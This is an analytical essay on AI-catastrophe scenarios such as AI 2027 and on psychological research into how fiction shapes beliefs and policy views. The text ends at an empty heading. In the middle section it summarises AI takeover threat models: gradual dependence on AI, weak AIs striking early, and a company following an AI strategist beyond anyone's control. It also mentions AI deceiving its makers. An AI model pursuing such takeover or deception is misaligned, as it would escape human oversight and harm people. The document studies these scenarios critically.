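Yudkowsky admits that he has treated fiction as history. When someone cited a weak character in a Vernor Vinge novel as evidence about brain implants, he protested that the character had lost most of his hardware, and only then remembered that the character was fictional.

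This argument works well against using films as evidence, but it is weaker against a scenario meant as a forecast. Kokotajlo, whose team meant *AI 2027* as a prediction, told Sun that "most fiction is dangerous to learn from". Yudkowsky also allows that an author's choices can be some evidence of what the author expects. A reader who respects Kokotajlo's record can treat the plot of *AI 2027* as expert opinion. But even an honest author has to choose one sequence of events, and "AI 2027" has become shorthand for many separate claims.

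### Working backwards from the ending

Pearl, who objects that scenario writers start from the apocalypse, called fiction "a cheat" in Gizmodo. A writer who works backwards from an ending only has to explain how it could have happened, and nearly any ending can be explained that way. Readers want to know how likely the ending is, given the world as it stands, and they can't judge that from the explanation. Similarly, the steps that led a lottery winner to buy the winning ticket are all ordinary, but knowing them doesn't help anyone estimate the odds of winning.

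If an author picks the most likely next step each time and arrives at a catastrophe, the ending is some evidence of where events are heading, at least in the author's view of the world. The ending isn't evidence of that when the author chose it first, as Citrini Research did with its market crash. The order of writing doesn't change the probability of a given chain of events.

Writing a scenario forwards, as *AI 2027* says it was written, can distort its timing. *Thoughts on AI 2027* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) compares the method to planning a building project by imagining the most plausible next step each time. People who plan this way expect to finish too early, an error called the planning fallacy. If each of ten stages independently has an 80 percent chance of running on time, the chance that none of them slips is only 11 percent. This is a reason to distrust a scenario's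 dates more than its ending.

### When multiplying the steps misleads

Critics can also misuse the conjunction rule. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario* (2025), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus likened the scenario's appeal to the Linda problem, then tried to estimate the probability of its darker ending. He supposed that the ending required eight unlikely events, gave each a 5 percent chance, treated them as independent and multiplied. The result, 0.05⁸, is about 4 in 100 billion.

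That result comes almost entirely from the assumptions. The steps in *AI 2027* are not independent, because AI that speeds up AI research makes every later advance more likely. If each of the eight steps had an 80 percent chance once the earlier ones had happened, the answer would be 17 percent. Marcus also thought it unlikely that reliable AI agents would truly be advancing AI research by the end of 2025. But Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated that by the autumn of 2026, AI's help with research was ahead of the scenario. Someone who had given that step a 5 percent chance should now treat it as having happened and, because the surprise was so large, also raise their estimates for the later steps.

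Yudkowsky calls this kind of mistake the Multiple-Stage Fallacy. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination, reasoning that Trump had to pass six stages with a 50 percent chance at each. Trump passed the first four. Silver's method then implied a 25 percent chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave him a 74 percent chance. Yudkowsky thinks people who multiply stages often fail to imagine how different the world would be if the earlier stages had gone well. He says they also forget that there may be other routes to the same outcome and are reluctant to give any stage a probability as high as 95 percent, so a long enough list of stages can make anything look impossible.

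Jeff Kaufman, whose estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) would work was one of Yudkowsky's targets, replied that the figures already took the earlier stages into account. Kaufman also wanted more examples before anyone called the method a fallacy. Kaufman has a point, because the multiplication itself is sound:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)

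The difficulty lies in the later terms, for which a forecaster has to judge events in a world that has already turned out strangely.

### What a scenario can still show

Even Tversky and Kahneman thought that scenarios could "establish the feasibility of outcomes". An outcome is at least as likely as any single path to it, so one coherent path is enough to answer someone who thinks a catastrophe is impossible. Pearl concedes in Gizmodo that such stories can clear away "mental fog" when people discuss a situation without thinking about what it would take to get there. But the path must have no gaps. Marcus complains that *AI 2027* describes a series of increasingly capable AI systems without explaining how anyone builds them, and that one of them "basically just happens, by magic". Where that complaint is fair, *AI 2027* assumes the possibility it needed to show.

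A scenario also gives critics specific claims to dispute. *Most Questionable Details in 'AI 2027'*, a list by a reader who otherwise admired the story, goes through it step by step and objects, for example, that a 50 percent speed-up in algorithmic progress by early 2026 was plausible but too fast. Such criticism is useful only if the scenario's author would change their view in some way after losing the argument. If the author answers every objection by saying that the same thing could happen some other way, the details are irrelevant.

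Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, agrees with critics that any single takeover story has too many specific details to be likely, but replies that there are many such stories. In one, companies and governments hand over decisions bit by bit until they depend on AI. In another, several fairly weak AIs turn on people early, each fearing that a stronger rival will act first. In a third, Google follows the advice of an AI strategist until no one can stop the company. If there were fifty such paths, each with a 1 percent chance, and no two could both happen, the chance of catastrophe would be 50 percent, even though each story would almost certainly be false.

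That sum is right only if no two paths can both happen. If the paths are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 percent. Sotala's paths can overlap, since he expects that a smaller AI disaster could disrupt institutions and so help bring about a larger one. They also end differently, some in world domination by an AI and others in a catastrophe that kills ten million people or more, so adding them makes sense only after deciding which outcome counts.

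The paths may also share a step. If all fifty require an AI with goals that its makers did not intend, and the chance of that is 20 percent, then their combined probability can't exceed 20 percent, however many more such paths the author adds. An objection to that step applies to every path, so it can't be answered by saying that the outcome could happen some other way. Hardly anyone can tell a 1 percent chance from a 0.1 percent chance by intuition, and fifty paths at 0.1 percent add up to only 5 percent. Guessing too high for each path therefore inflates the total, just as guessing too low for each step in a single path makes the product too small.

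A fair count of possible outcomes would include the paths that end well. Marcus faults *AI 2027* for not seriously analysing alternatives. *Scenario forecasting*, from the OTexts forecasting textbook, says forecasters usually present best, middle and worst cases, any of which may be improbable. Tversky and Kahneman warned that people who judge probability by scenarios rate an outcome that needs a series of likely steps, such as a plan's success, above an equally probable one that can come about in many unlikely ways, such as the plan's failure. An AI's plan to take over and a company's plan to keep its AI under control could each fail in many ways that no one would bother to write up as a story.

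### Dangers that make poor scenes

Fiction also affects which dangers people think about. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom reasoned that if films and novels shape people's sense of which futures are realistic, people will overestimate the dangers that make good stories. He called this good-story bias. He noted that few films show humanity going extinct suddenly and without warning, because that would be no fun to watch, although it may be much more probable than an invasion that human heroes defeat. His remedy was to give more credence to dull possibilities and less to dramatic ones. He thought this correction might raise the estimate of total risk rather than lower it.

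Bostrom made this argument conditionally and described the evidence on how people misjudge risks as ambiguous, but the experiments on imagination give it some support. The gradual takeover that Sotala describes has no escape, no battle and no single day on which people lose control, so readers may find it harder to picture than a robot army and therefore judge it less likely.

An author can portray a slow danger through scenes, but doing so requires adding detail. *Europe 2031* is about a slow loss of bargaining power, yet its opening, as quoted by Gizmodo, shows a woman gripping the edge of a bathroom sink in Washington, her hands shaking.

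## How a story changes beliefs, even when it is labelled fiction

Psychologists have found over decades of testing that stories, on average, modestly change what people believe about the real world. Telling readers that the events are invented doesn't reliably prevent this.

### What happens while someone reads

The best-known explanation is transportation, which means being absorbed in a story, with attention, mental imagery and feeling fixed on its events. Appel and Richter (2007), in *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time*, describe it as a mental journey during which the story's world partly replaces the real one. While readers are absorbed, they judge a statement by whether it fits the story. Someone who badly wants to know whether a hostage will escape is unlikely to stop to check what the characters say about medicine.

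Psychologists usually measure transportation, or absorption in a story, with a questionnaire afterwards that asks people how strongly the story affected them and how easily they could picture its events. People with high scores tend to agree more with the views in the story. Absorption may cause that agreement, but readers who already partly agree with a story may also become absorbed in it more easily.

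Another explanation concerns counterarguing, which means thinking up objections to a message while taking it in. People often do this when they notice that someone wants to change their mind. *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research* (Oschatz and Marker, 2020) collects several reasons why a story might prevent it. Absorbed readers may not notice that anyone is trying to persuade them, may have too little attention left for objections, or may not want to spoil their enjoyment. They may also come to trust a character in a way they would not trust a campaigner.

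The psychologist Richard Gerrig, whose work Appel and Richter build on, argued that people accept a claim as they take it in, and that rejecting it requires a separate effort. If so, a story can persuade readers just by keeping them too busy to make that effort. There is little direct evidence for any of this. Appel and Maleckar reviewed the research in *The Influence of Paratext on Narrative Persuasion* (2012) and found only tentative support for the idea that absorbed readers change their beliefs because they raise fewer objections.

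A story may become more persuasive as time passes, which psychologists call a sleeper effect. A reader who knows that a story is fiction has a reason to discount what the characters say. Weeks later, that reader may remember a claim but not where it came from, and so have lost the reason to doubt it. This requires people to forget the source faster than the content, or at least to stop connecting the two. Appel and Richter cite work by Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003) in which readers could usually tell which information had come from a story soon after finishing it, but became less accurate after a delay.

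### How far stories move people

*The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025), the largest review of the experiments so far, combined 77 experimental comparisons with 24,380 participants. In 63 of them, researchers compared people randomly given a film, television, radio or podcast story with people given no message or an unrelated one. The stories moved attitudes in the intended direction by 0.276 standard deviations and beliefs by 0.316. The standard deviation measures how far people's answers spread around the average, and using it as the unit lets researchers compare experiments that used different questionnaires.

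If attitudes in both groups follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with the same spread, a difference of 0.276 SD means that about 61 percent of the people who got the story score above the average of those who did not, compared with 50 percent of those who did not. For beliefs the figure is about 62 percent. If someone picked one person at random from each group, the person who got the story would have the attitude closer to it about 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. A shift of that size could matter in an audience of a million, though nobody would notice it in a single reader.

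The effect may also be smaller outside the laboratory. Rahmani and colleagues pooled all types of outcome and found an average effect of 0.322 SD in laboratory experiments but only 0.112 SD in field experiments, where people met the story in more natural conditions. The field estimate is too uncertain to rule out zero. Someone who skims a scenario online is in a situation more like the field experiments.

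This evidence has two gaps that matter for fictional warnings. Many of these experiments dealt with health or prejudice, and all of them used film or audio, so they did not test written scenarios. Braddock and Dillard (2016), in *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives*, also found that stories shift beliefs and attitudes and could detect no difference between media, so it is reasonable to expect roughly similar effects from text. The second gap is harder to fill. People who publish warnings often want the public to see a danger as more important, but only four of the experiments in Rahmani and colleagues' review measured how important people thought an issue was. Together, those four gave an estimate of 0.163 SD, with a margin of error that includes zero.

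A campaigner choosing between a story and a plain article also needs to know whether the story is more persuasive. Rahmani and colleagues found 14 comparisons of stories with non-narrative messages that had equivalent content, such as a lecture-style film about the same disease. Oschatz and Marker had earlier combined a different set of 14 experiments, covering print as well as film and audio, that tested people immediately and again after a delay. The table gives the estimates in standard deviations (SD), with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets for the comparisons with non-narrative messages.

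| Outcome | Story against no message or an unrelated one (Rahmani and colleagues) | Story against a non-narrative message (Rahmani and colleagues) | Story against a non-narrative message (Oschatz and Marker) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitudes | 0.28 | 0.44 (−0.54 to 1.43) | 0.17 (0.04 to 0.30) |
| Beliefs | 0.32 | 0.01 (−0.32 to 0.34) | 0.02 (−0.12 to 0.17) |
| Intentions | 0.30 | 0.11 (−0.25 to 0.47) | 0.16 (0.07 to 0.26) |
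| Behaviour | 0.21 | 0.14 (−0.16 to 0.44) | 0.15 (0.01 to 0.28), after a delay only |

Rahmani and colleagues found no statistically significant advantage for stories on any single outcome or on all outcomes combined, for which the estimate was 0.231. Their intervals are so wide that stories could be much better than plain messages or somewhat worse. Oschatz and Marker's estimates are more precise and show a small advantage for stories on attitudes and intentions. Neither team found an advantage on beliefs. A story may make people feel more strongly about a danger, or more inclined to act on it, without convincing them of the facts any better than a plain message would.

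Rahmani and colleagues suggest that stories may work mainly by attracting people who would never open a leaflet. In several of these experiments, participants did enjoy the story more than the equivalent plain message. But none of the experiments compared the two while letting people turn the message down, so it is still a guess that stories reach more people.

Oschatz and Marker also tested whether transportation explains the advantage they found. In the experiments that had measured it, stories raised transportation by 0.21 compared with plain messages, and each unit of transportation went with a 0.05 increase in persuasion. Transportation therefore accounts for 0.21 × 0.05, or about 0.01, of the story's effect, and the other 0.13 came from something else. In the measurements taken after a delay, they could not distinguish its contribution from zero. They had few experiments, and a questionnaire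 filled in afterwards may be a poor measure of absorption. But if these figures are right, the most popular explanation of why stories persuade accounts for less than a tenth of their advantage over plain messages.

### False facts from a kidnapping story

Most of those experiments measured whether people accepted a story's main message. Readers can also pick up incidental claims that have nothing to do with the plot. Gerrig and Deborah Prentice tested this in 1991 with a story called *The Kidnapping*, in which a radical political group takes a student prisoner. He learns at the end that his parents, his friends and an actor staged the whole thing. The characters exchange remarks about the real world, half of them false, such as the claim that most forms of mental illness are contagious. Readers who had seen the false version of a claim took longer afterwards to say whether it was true. In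 later experiments with similar material, readers also became more likely to agree with the false claims.

Appel and Richter wanted to know whether the effect lasts. They translated the story into German and changed its setting to Heidelberg. All 23 people who read this version in a pilot test recognised it as fiction, but they thought it didn't read quite like literature, so Appel and Richter added a love story. The final text was 19 pages long and contained 16 claims, eight true and eight false. In a second version, they made the true claims false and the false claims true.

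The experiment had 81 participants, many of them students. Fifty-eight read *The Kidnapping* and 23 read an unrelated story. Half rated their agreement with the claims on a nine-point scale right after reading, and the other half about two weeks later. Immediately after reading, people who had seen a false claim agreed with the truth 0.34 points less than the comparison group. Two weeks later the gap was 0.61 points. True claims had no detectable effect at either time, perhaps because readers already believed them.

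Readers of *The Kidnapping* had no reason to think that Brad existed, yet they accepted medical misinformation from the characters around him. Enjoying effortful thinking, which psychologists call need for cognition, did not protect Appel and Richter's readers from the false claims. This is good evidence that people learn false facts from fiction, and it applies directly to the background claims in AI scenarios, such as the Citrini memo's figures on white-collar workers.

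The evidence that the effect grows is much weaker. Appel and Richter measured different people at the two times, so they did not track whether any one reader became more convinced. Their statistical test showed that the gap between the effects of true and false claims had widened over the two weeks. But the change for false claims alone, from 0.34 to 0.61, is only about one and a half times its standard error, so chance could easily produce it. They did not test whether readers had forgotten where the claims came from. They suggested testing this by reminding people of the source before asking for their beliefs, to see whether the sleeper effect disappears.

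Later evidence mostly suggests that a story's effect on beliefs lasts. Rahmani and colleagues found an average effect of 0.268 standard deviations when measured immediately and 0.199 when measured later, a difference that could be due to chance. But that comparison mixes different experiments. When researchers measured the effect at both times in the same experiment, it almost always shrank, though some of it lasted more than a year.

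Oschatz and Marker instead measured the advantage of stories over plain messages. It was 0.14 SD immediately and 0.16 SD after an average of two months, which they interpret as an advantage that lasts but does not grow. The advantage would also stay stable if the effects of both kinds of message weakened by the same amount. In one of their calculations, the advantage fell by 0.002 SD for each day that researchers waited before measuring again. They describe this decline as close to zero, but over two months it would add up to 0.12 SD, most of the advantage. That is hard to reconcile with their steady averages, and 14 experiments are too few to tell whether the advantage declines.

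Sleeper effects may still occur in some conditions. PsyPost's *Shocking headlines spark initial doubt but eventually build belief* describes one for sensational health news, which readers doubted at first but later believed. The researchers used only true information because they didn't want to plant false beliefs. According to the article, a label might fail in the same way if people forget the warning and remember the claim. The safest assumption is that whatever readers learn from a fictional warning, including its mistakes, will fade slowly.

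### Fact, fiction and fake

Early experiments suggest that readers do not discount fiction heavily. Several gave people the same text labelled as either fact or fiction, and found no difference in how much it persuaded them. Melanie Green and Timothy Brock even told some readers that a story was a dream. According to a review by Appel and Maleckar, this reduced neither their absorption in the story nor how much it changed their beliefs.

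Green, Garst and colleagues (2006), in *Fact versus fiction labeling*, ran two experiments in which 392 students read a speech arguing for a position they were likely to disagree with. The researchers presented the speech either as a real event or as a dramatic creation. Speeches labelled as fact were no more persuasive than those labelled as fiction. The researchers also varied whether the arguments were strong or weak, to measure how carefully the students read, since careful readers respond to the difference. Students who don't usually enjoy effortful thinking read more critically when they believed the speech was real, unless the topic affected them personally, in which case everyone read critically. A fiction label may therefore lead some people to read less critically. These experiments are weaker evidence about stories, because a speech has no plot to absorb the reader.

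Appel and Maleckar tested a harsher label, "fake", meaning an untrue story intended to deceive. They first asked 135 students what they expected from news, fiction and fake stories. The students expected news to be the most trustworthy and useful, fake stories the least, and fiction to fall in between. They expected fiction to be the most absorbing. The students clearly understood the labels, which matters because misunderstanding might have been why labels failed in earlier experiments.

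The main experiment had 186 adults from a British online panel. Most of them read *Murder at the Mall*, in which a stranger with a knife kills a child who is out shopping with her family. The ending reveals that the killer is a psychiatric patient who has attacked people before. Appel and Maleckar introduced the story as non-fiction, fiction or fake, and repeated the label in bold capitals on the next page. A comparison group read an unrelated story with no label. Everyone then answered five questions about how dangerous psychiatric patients are.

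| What people read | Number of people | Average belief that patients are dangerous (1 to 7) | Difference from the comparison group (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated story | 70 | 3.90 | – |
| The murder story, as non-fiction | 36 | 4.79 | 0.96 |
| The murder story, as fiction | 40 | 4.94 | 1.12 |
| The murder story, as fake | 40 | 4.46 | 0.59 |

The story changed beliefs under every label. Even when readers had been told that it was a fake, about 72 percent of them would score above the average person in the comparison group, again assuming a bell curve. The effect was about half as large with the fake label as with the fiction label, partly because readers were less absorbed, by their own report, in a story labelled fake. The gap between fake and non-fiction was not statistically significant for readers as a whole, but it was for people with a high need for cognition, who believed the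 non-fiction version more.

That result fits the finding on false facts in *The Kidnapping*. People who like to think hard were no better at resisting a false claim in a story they simply knew to be fiction, but they did take account of a label describing the author as dishonest. A fiction label doesn't imply dishonesty, because readers expect novelists to make things up.

Appel and Maleckar used only one story, an unusually upsetting one, and measured beliefs right after people had read it. The effects were three or four times the average that Rahmani and colleagues found for attitudes, except with the fake label, where the effect was about twice that average. Each group had so few readers that the experiment could have missed a real difference between labels. Based on the published figures, the non-fiction label could have been up to about 0.3 points more persuasive than the fiction label.

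Other work suggests that calling a story true can make some difference. The three studies in *Amazing but true* indicate that readers rely more on factual stories when they update their beliefs about the world. Readers also preferred stories that were presented as true but written like fiction. The Citrini memo was written in that style, though it was not labelled as true. Braddock and Dillard found mixed results when they tested whether fictional stories were less persuasive than true ones. In Oschatz and Marker's delayed measurements, the advantage over plain messages was 0.11 SD for true stories and 0.08 SD for fictional ones. Only the figure for true stories was clearly above zero, and only four of their experiments used true stories. Overall, the evidence suggests that a fiction label sometimes reduces persuasion a little, but can't be relied on to do more.

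Labelling a text as AI-written may be no more effective than labelling it as fiction. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) describes an experiment with 1,601 Americans in which messages about public policy stayed persuasive after people learned that an AI had written them.

### Knowing that a story should not count

People who discover that a story was false may want to correct their beliefs but be unable to, according to the Institute for Public Relations' summary of a 2011 article by Green and John Donahue. They would have to know how much the story had changed their beliefs, and few people keep track of that.

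Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026), in *Learning From False Stories*, designed an experiment in which the correct adjustment was obvious. They asked 1,500 people to guess what percentage of analysts had rated an imaginary company favourably. Any percentage was equally likely at the start, so the best guess was 50. Participants then saw one analyst's verdict, good or bad, which for some companies came with a short story supporting it. In some cases, they then learned that everything they had just seen was about a different company, so they should have gone back to 50.

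Participants' guesses ended up about 1 percentage point from the right answer after a bare verdict, but stayed 4.2 points away, in the direction of the story, after a verdict with a story. The effect persisted in another version of the experiment, in which people knew from the outset that the information was irrelevant. It disappeared when the stories were more neutral, which suggests that it depends on the story being clearly favourable or unfavourable. Participants were also more confident in their guesses after an irrelevant story than after an irrelevant verdict, although those guesses were less accurate.

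Musolff and colleagues think a story makes people imagine the company, which brings similar companies to mind. When people learn that the story is irrelevant, they can discard the analyst's verdict but not the impression left by those other companies. When participants described the company aloud, their tone of voice still reflected the discredited story. Some people knew the story had affected them but did not fully correct for it. About a third of the average effect came from people who said the story had not influenced them at all.

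Four points is a small change, and the experiment was about company ratings, with almost no plot and no fiction label. Unlike the label experiments, though, it rules out the possibility that people had a good reason to learn from the story. Readers of *Murder at the Mall* might have had one, since novelists can know a great deal about people, but nobody has a reason to learn about one company from a story about another. So a story can change people's beliefs even when they know why it shouldn't.

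The situation is less clear in ordinary reading, because a fiction label does not bear on the beliefs that change. Readers who knew that *Murder at the Mall* was fiction knew that the murder had not happened, but the story changed their beliefs about psychiatric patients in general. Even a true account would have given them little reason to change those beliefs, since one real murder is very weak evidence about how dangerous patients are. Fiction may persuade as well as fact partly because people draw too much from a single case of either.

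Someone can understand that a story is labelled fiction and still change their beliefs because of it. A reader of *AI 2027* who knows that its AI company, OpenBrain, does not exist may still end up more convinced that real AI systems will deceive their makers. The reader could be mistaken, or the story could have drawn attention to a danger they had never considered. People who publish warnings as fiction are counting on the second possibility, but they can't choose which parts of the story readers will go on believing.

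## What experiments show about stories on AI and technology policy

Few experiments come close to testing a fictional warning about AI. Researchers have shown people invented stories about satellites, climate policy and dystopian governments, as well as alarming non-fiction about AI. None of the closest studies randomly assigned people to read about an invented AI catastrophe and compared their policy views with those of people who hadn't. Any estimate of how a scenario such as *AI 2027* changes those views therefore has to rely on studies that share either its form or its subject.

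### Co-writing a story about one's own life

In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested AIM, a system that helps people write fiction about themselves. AIM asks for details of a person's life and uses a language model to write the opening of a story in which a policy risk has affected that person. The person continues the story, and the system suggests a few more words when they pause. Participants accepted only 4,068 of 23,496 suggestions.

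The researchers tested whether writing such a story would increase psychological closeness, the sense that a risk bears on one's own life, and whether it would also change policy views. They preregistered both experiments, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance.

The first experiment, on science funding, had 1,007 participants. A third of them wrote about waiting 14 months for a specialist appointment because of cuts to the grants that train specialists. Another third read a story about a girl who recovered from cancer thanks to a new immunotherapy. The rest used AIM to write about something unrelated, either meeting a celebrity or sounds turning into colours. The second experiment, with 894 participants, used the same three conditions for a different subject, a cyberattack on satellites that disrupts everyday life. Its reading group read a hypothetical attack scenario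 from a NATO workshop. The table gives the effect of AIM in standard deviations (SD).

| Outcome | AIM against reading a story | AIM against writing about something unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Science funding: closeness | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Science funding: policy attitudes | 0.16 | 0.10 (could be chance) |
| Satellite security: closeness | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| Satellite security: policy attitudes | 0.54 | 0.67 |

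AIM made both risks feel closer by almost the same amount, but it strongly changed policy attitudes only on satellite security. Ashkinaze and colleagues think this is because people already had settled opinions about science funding. Science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellite security over the previous two years, and political ideology explained about six times as much of the variation in attitudes to it. Participants who knew little about science funding changed their views by 0.32 SD compared with the reading group, while those who knew more hardly changed theirs.

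The explanation is plausible, but the researchers also changed their questions between the experiments. They measured attitudes to science funding with two questions, one on what share of federal spending should go to the National Institutes of Health. For satellites, they used seven sliders covering importance, spending and voting intentions. Some of the difference in results between the two topics may therefore come from better measurement.

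The texts in the reading groups are more like a published scenario than AIM is, because everyone reads the same words. Subtracting one column of the table from the other gives a rough estimate of the effect of reading them, compared with writing about something unrelated. The NATO scenario made an attack on satellites feel about 0.52 SD closer but moved policy attitudes by only about 0.13 SD. The cancer story made science funding feel about 0.44 SD closer and left attitudes roughly unchanged. A written warning may make a danger feel closer without much changing what readers think should be done about it.

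Participants' comments suggest two reasons why. Some people in the science funding experiment said they became absorbed in their own medical predicament and lost sight of funding as a policy question. Others did not believe details such as the 14-month wait, though it helped some people imagine the consequences of cuts. In the satellite experiment, 29 of the 78 substantive complaints were about plausibility, and one participant called the story "a bit too doomsday to be believable." Detail can make a story more convincing, as the experiments on the conjunction fallacy found, but only if readers believe it.

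Ashkinaze and colleagues measured everything immediately after the task, so they could not tell how long the effects last. How close a risk feels does not show how large it is, and the researchers warn that someone could use a system like theirs to make an invented risk feel personal.

Stories set in the future do not always persuade people more than plain facts. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,654 participants that tested climate messages for parents, written by AI in the voice of someone living in the future. Neither personalised nor generic letters increased support for climate policies or willingness to donate to an environmental charity compared with a factual report. The letters may still have had some effect, since the report may have moved people too. The result fits the idea that stories change little when people have already made up their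 minds, as many have on climate.

### "Killer robots" and science fiction viewers

Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons, which can attack without a human decision, call them "killer robots". Their opponents accuse them of using images from films to frighten the public. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested this accusation and described their results on the site Good Authority.

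Researchers surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans. Some people read questions about "killer robots" and others about autonomous weapons. Half said which science fiction films and series they had seen and then gave their views on the weapons, while the other half did so in the reverse order. Neither the phrase nor the reminder of science fiction had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and their opposition was stronger if the questions about films came first.

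Young and Carpenter concluded that autonomous weapons themselves worry Americans more than the campaigners' language does. When asked to explain their views, only a few people mentioned science fiction.

Young and Carpenter's experiment is good evidence that a frightening name adds little, but weaker evidence about stories, because nobody watched or read one during the survey. They also could not control how much science fiction people had watched over their lives, and those who choose to watch a lot of it may differ from other people in ways that affect their views on weapons. Reminding people of murderous robots also doesn't measure the earlier effect of films. If nearly everyone in the sample had absorbed the idea years before, mentioning it again would change nothing, even if films had shaped opinion.

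### True stories in legislators' inboxes

Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, tested whether stories engage legislators, who might be expected to resist them more than the public does, especially on a technical subject. Working with an AI think tank, they emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices about AI policy. Some offices received a narrative, some expert information, and a control group only background on the think tank. The researchers recorded who clicked on the links and who registered for or attended a webinar.

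Expert information raised engagement by 28 percent over the control emails, and narratives raised it by 34 percent. Narratives therefore drew only about 5 percent more engagement than expert information (1.34/1.28), and Schiff and Schiff treat the two as equally effective. The result still suggests that legislators respond to more than facts and figures on AI.

The narratives were factual. According to Schiff and Schiff's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, one concerned Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition, and another concerned growing competition between the United States and China. A legislator who clicked on the Williams story was responding to a real event. An invented arrest might have drawn as many clicks, but the think tank might also have lost its credibility once someone looked it up.

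A click also shows that someone in the office was curious, but not whether the legislator changed their mind or voted differently. The researchers sent the emails in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT, when an email about AI policy was more unusual. They found more engagement in states with less prior experience of AI, so the same emails might do less well today.

### Doomsday articles and a talk at Harvard

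Two studies from 2026 tested alarming nonfiction material about AI itself. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) included such material as a side test in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They mainly asked whether people think differently about AI when a text describes it in human terms, for example by referring to how a model "thinks". They gave 718 people neutral articles written either with or without such terms and found little or no difference, much as Young and Carpenter had with "killer robots".

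To check that their survey could detect a change of mind at all, they had another 97 people read a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles on catastrophic risks from AI. One passage said that AI "may soon rival the immense power of nuclear weapons". Everyone answered questions before and after reading.

The researchers reported the changes as Bayes factors. A factor of 10 means that the answers are ten times more probable if there was a real change than if there was none. Belief that AI has a positive effect on society fell, with a factor of about 147,000, as did confidence that testing can make AI safe, with a factor of about 37. But the evidence favoured no change in people's overall expectations about AI replacing human workers and experts. The result was inconclusive for people's views on whether humans might lose control of AI, the central fear in *AI 2027*.

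*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of the audience before and after a Harvard talk in March 2026. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, summarised the book's argument for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. About 180 people came, and 89 of them completed both surveys.

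The surveys asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or something similarly severe and permanent if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The average answer rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Twenty-nine people moved to a higher range, six moved to a lower one, and 54 stayed in the same one. The audience's starting average was far above the median of 5 percent that AI researchers gave in answer to a similar question in 2023, though that question did not ask them to assume unimpeded development.

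Answers changed in both studies, but without a control group, neither study can show how much of the change came from the content. People who have just heard or read a series of warnings can guess which answer the researchers expect. At Harvard, one of the researchers gave the warnings himself, although the survey was anonymous. People can also rethink their first answer because they are asked the same question twice.

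A control group that heard a talk on another subject and answered the same questions twice would have dealt with much of this. Hou and colleagues already had people reading neutral articles, but they compared the doomsday readers' answers only with those readers' own earlier answers. A control group would not have solved the other problem at Harvard, which is that people chose to attend an evening event with an alarming title, so the talk might not have the same effect on people who would have stayed at home.

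In the Harvard survey, nine of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the topic raised their estimates, and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised theirs and two lowered them. Ten people are too few to support a conclusion about experts, but the better-controlled AIM experiments also had their largest effects on people who knew little about the subject. If that holds for AI, published scenarios will have less effect on policy views as more people form opinions about AI from the news and from using it.

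### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a line that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out the reasoning behind this objection in roughly these steps:

1. Talk of existential risk has certain effects, such as more hype and more investment in AI.
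2. If it has those effects, it distracts from the harm that AI does now.
3. It therefore distracts from the harm that AI does now.

The analysis questions both premises. The success of ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the worry, in which case the worry did not cause the investment. More investment also would not necessarily stop anyone from dealing with current harms. The analysis grants that technology executives who resist regulation and argue for self-regulation could be a distraction, but questions whether talk of existential risk made them prominent.

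A simpler version of the objection is that people who hear about extinction will worry less about bias, misinformation and lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as an existential threat, about its immediate harms or about its benefits. A control group saw none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so the experiments tested the effect of alarming news rather than fiction.

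In the first experiment, run in February 2024, the headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. They also raised ratings of its capacity to cause immediate harms by 0.18 points, whereas a distraction effect would have lowered those ratings.

In the second experiment, in May, people who had seen the headlines about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result that critics could cite. But it fell just short of statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses, which makes chance findings more likely. In the same experiment, the headlines seemed, if anything, to make people think immediate harms were more likely. In the third and largest experiment, with 4,800 people in June, neither rating dropped. In every group, people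 thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than catastrophe, and more likely to do so.

Together, the three experiments make it unlikely that a few headlines distract individual readers, though a long and gripping story might hold their attention differently. Survey respondents can also rate every danger nine out of ten, whereas a parliamentary committee with time for one hearing has to choose among them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential policy agendas can leave documented harms less visible, an effect that Hoes and Gilardi did not test.

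### Dystopian fiction and political violence

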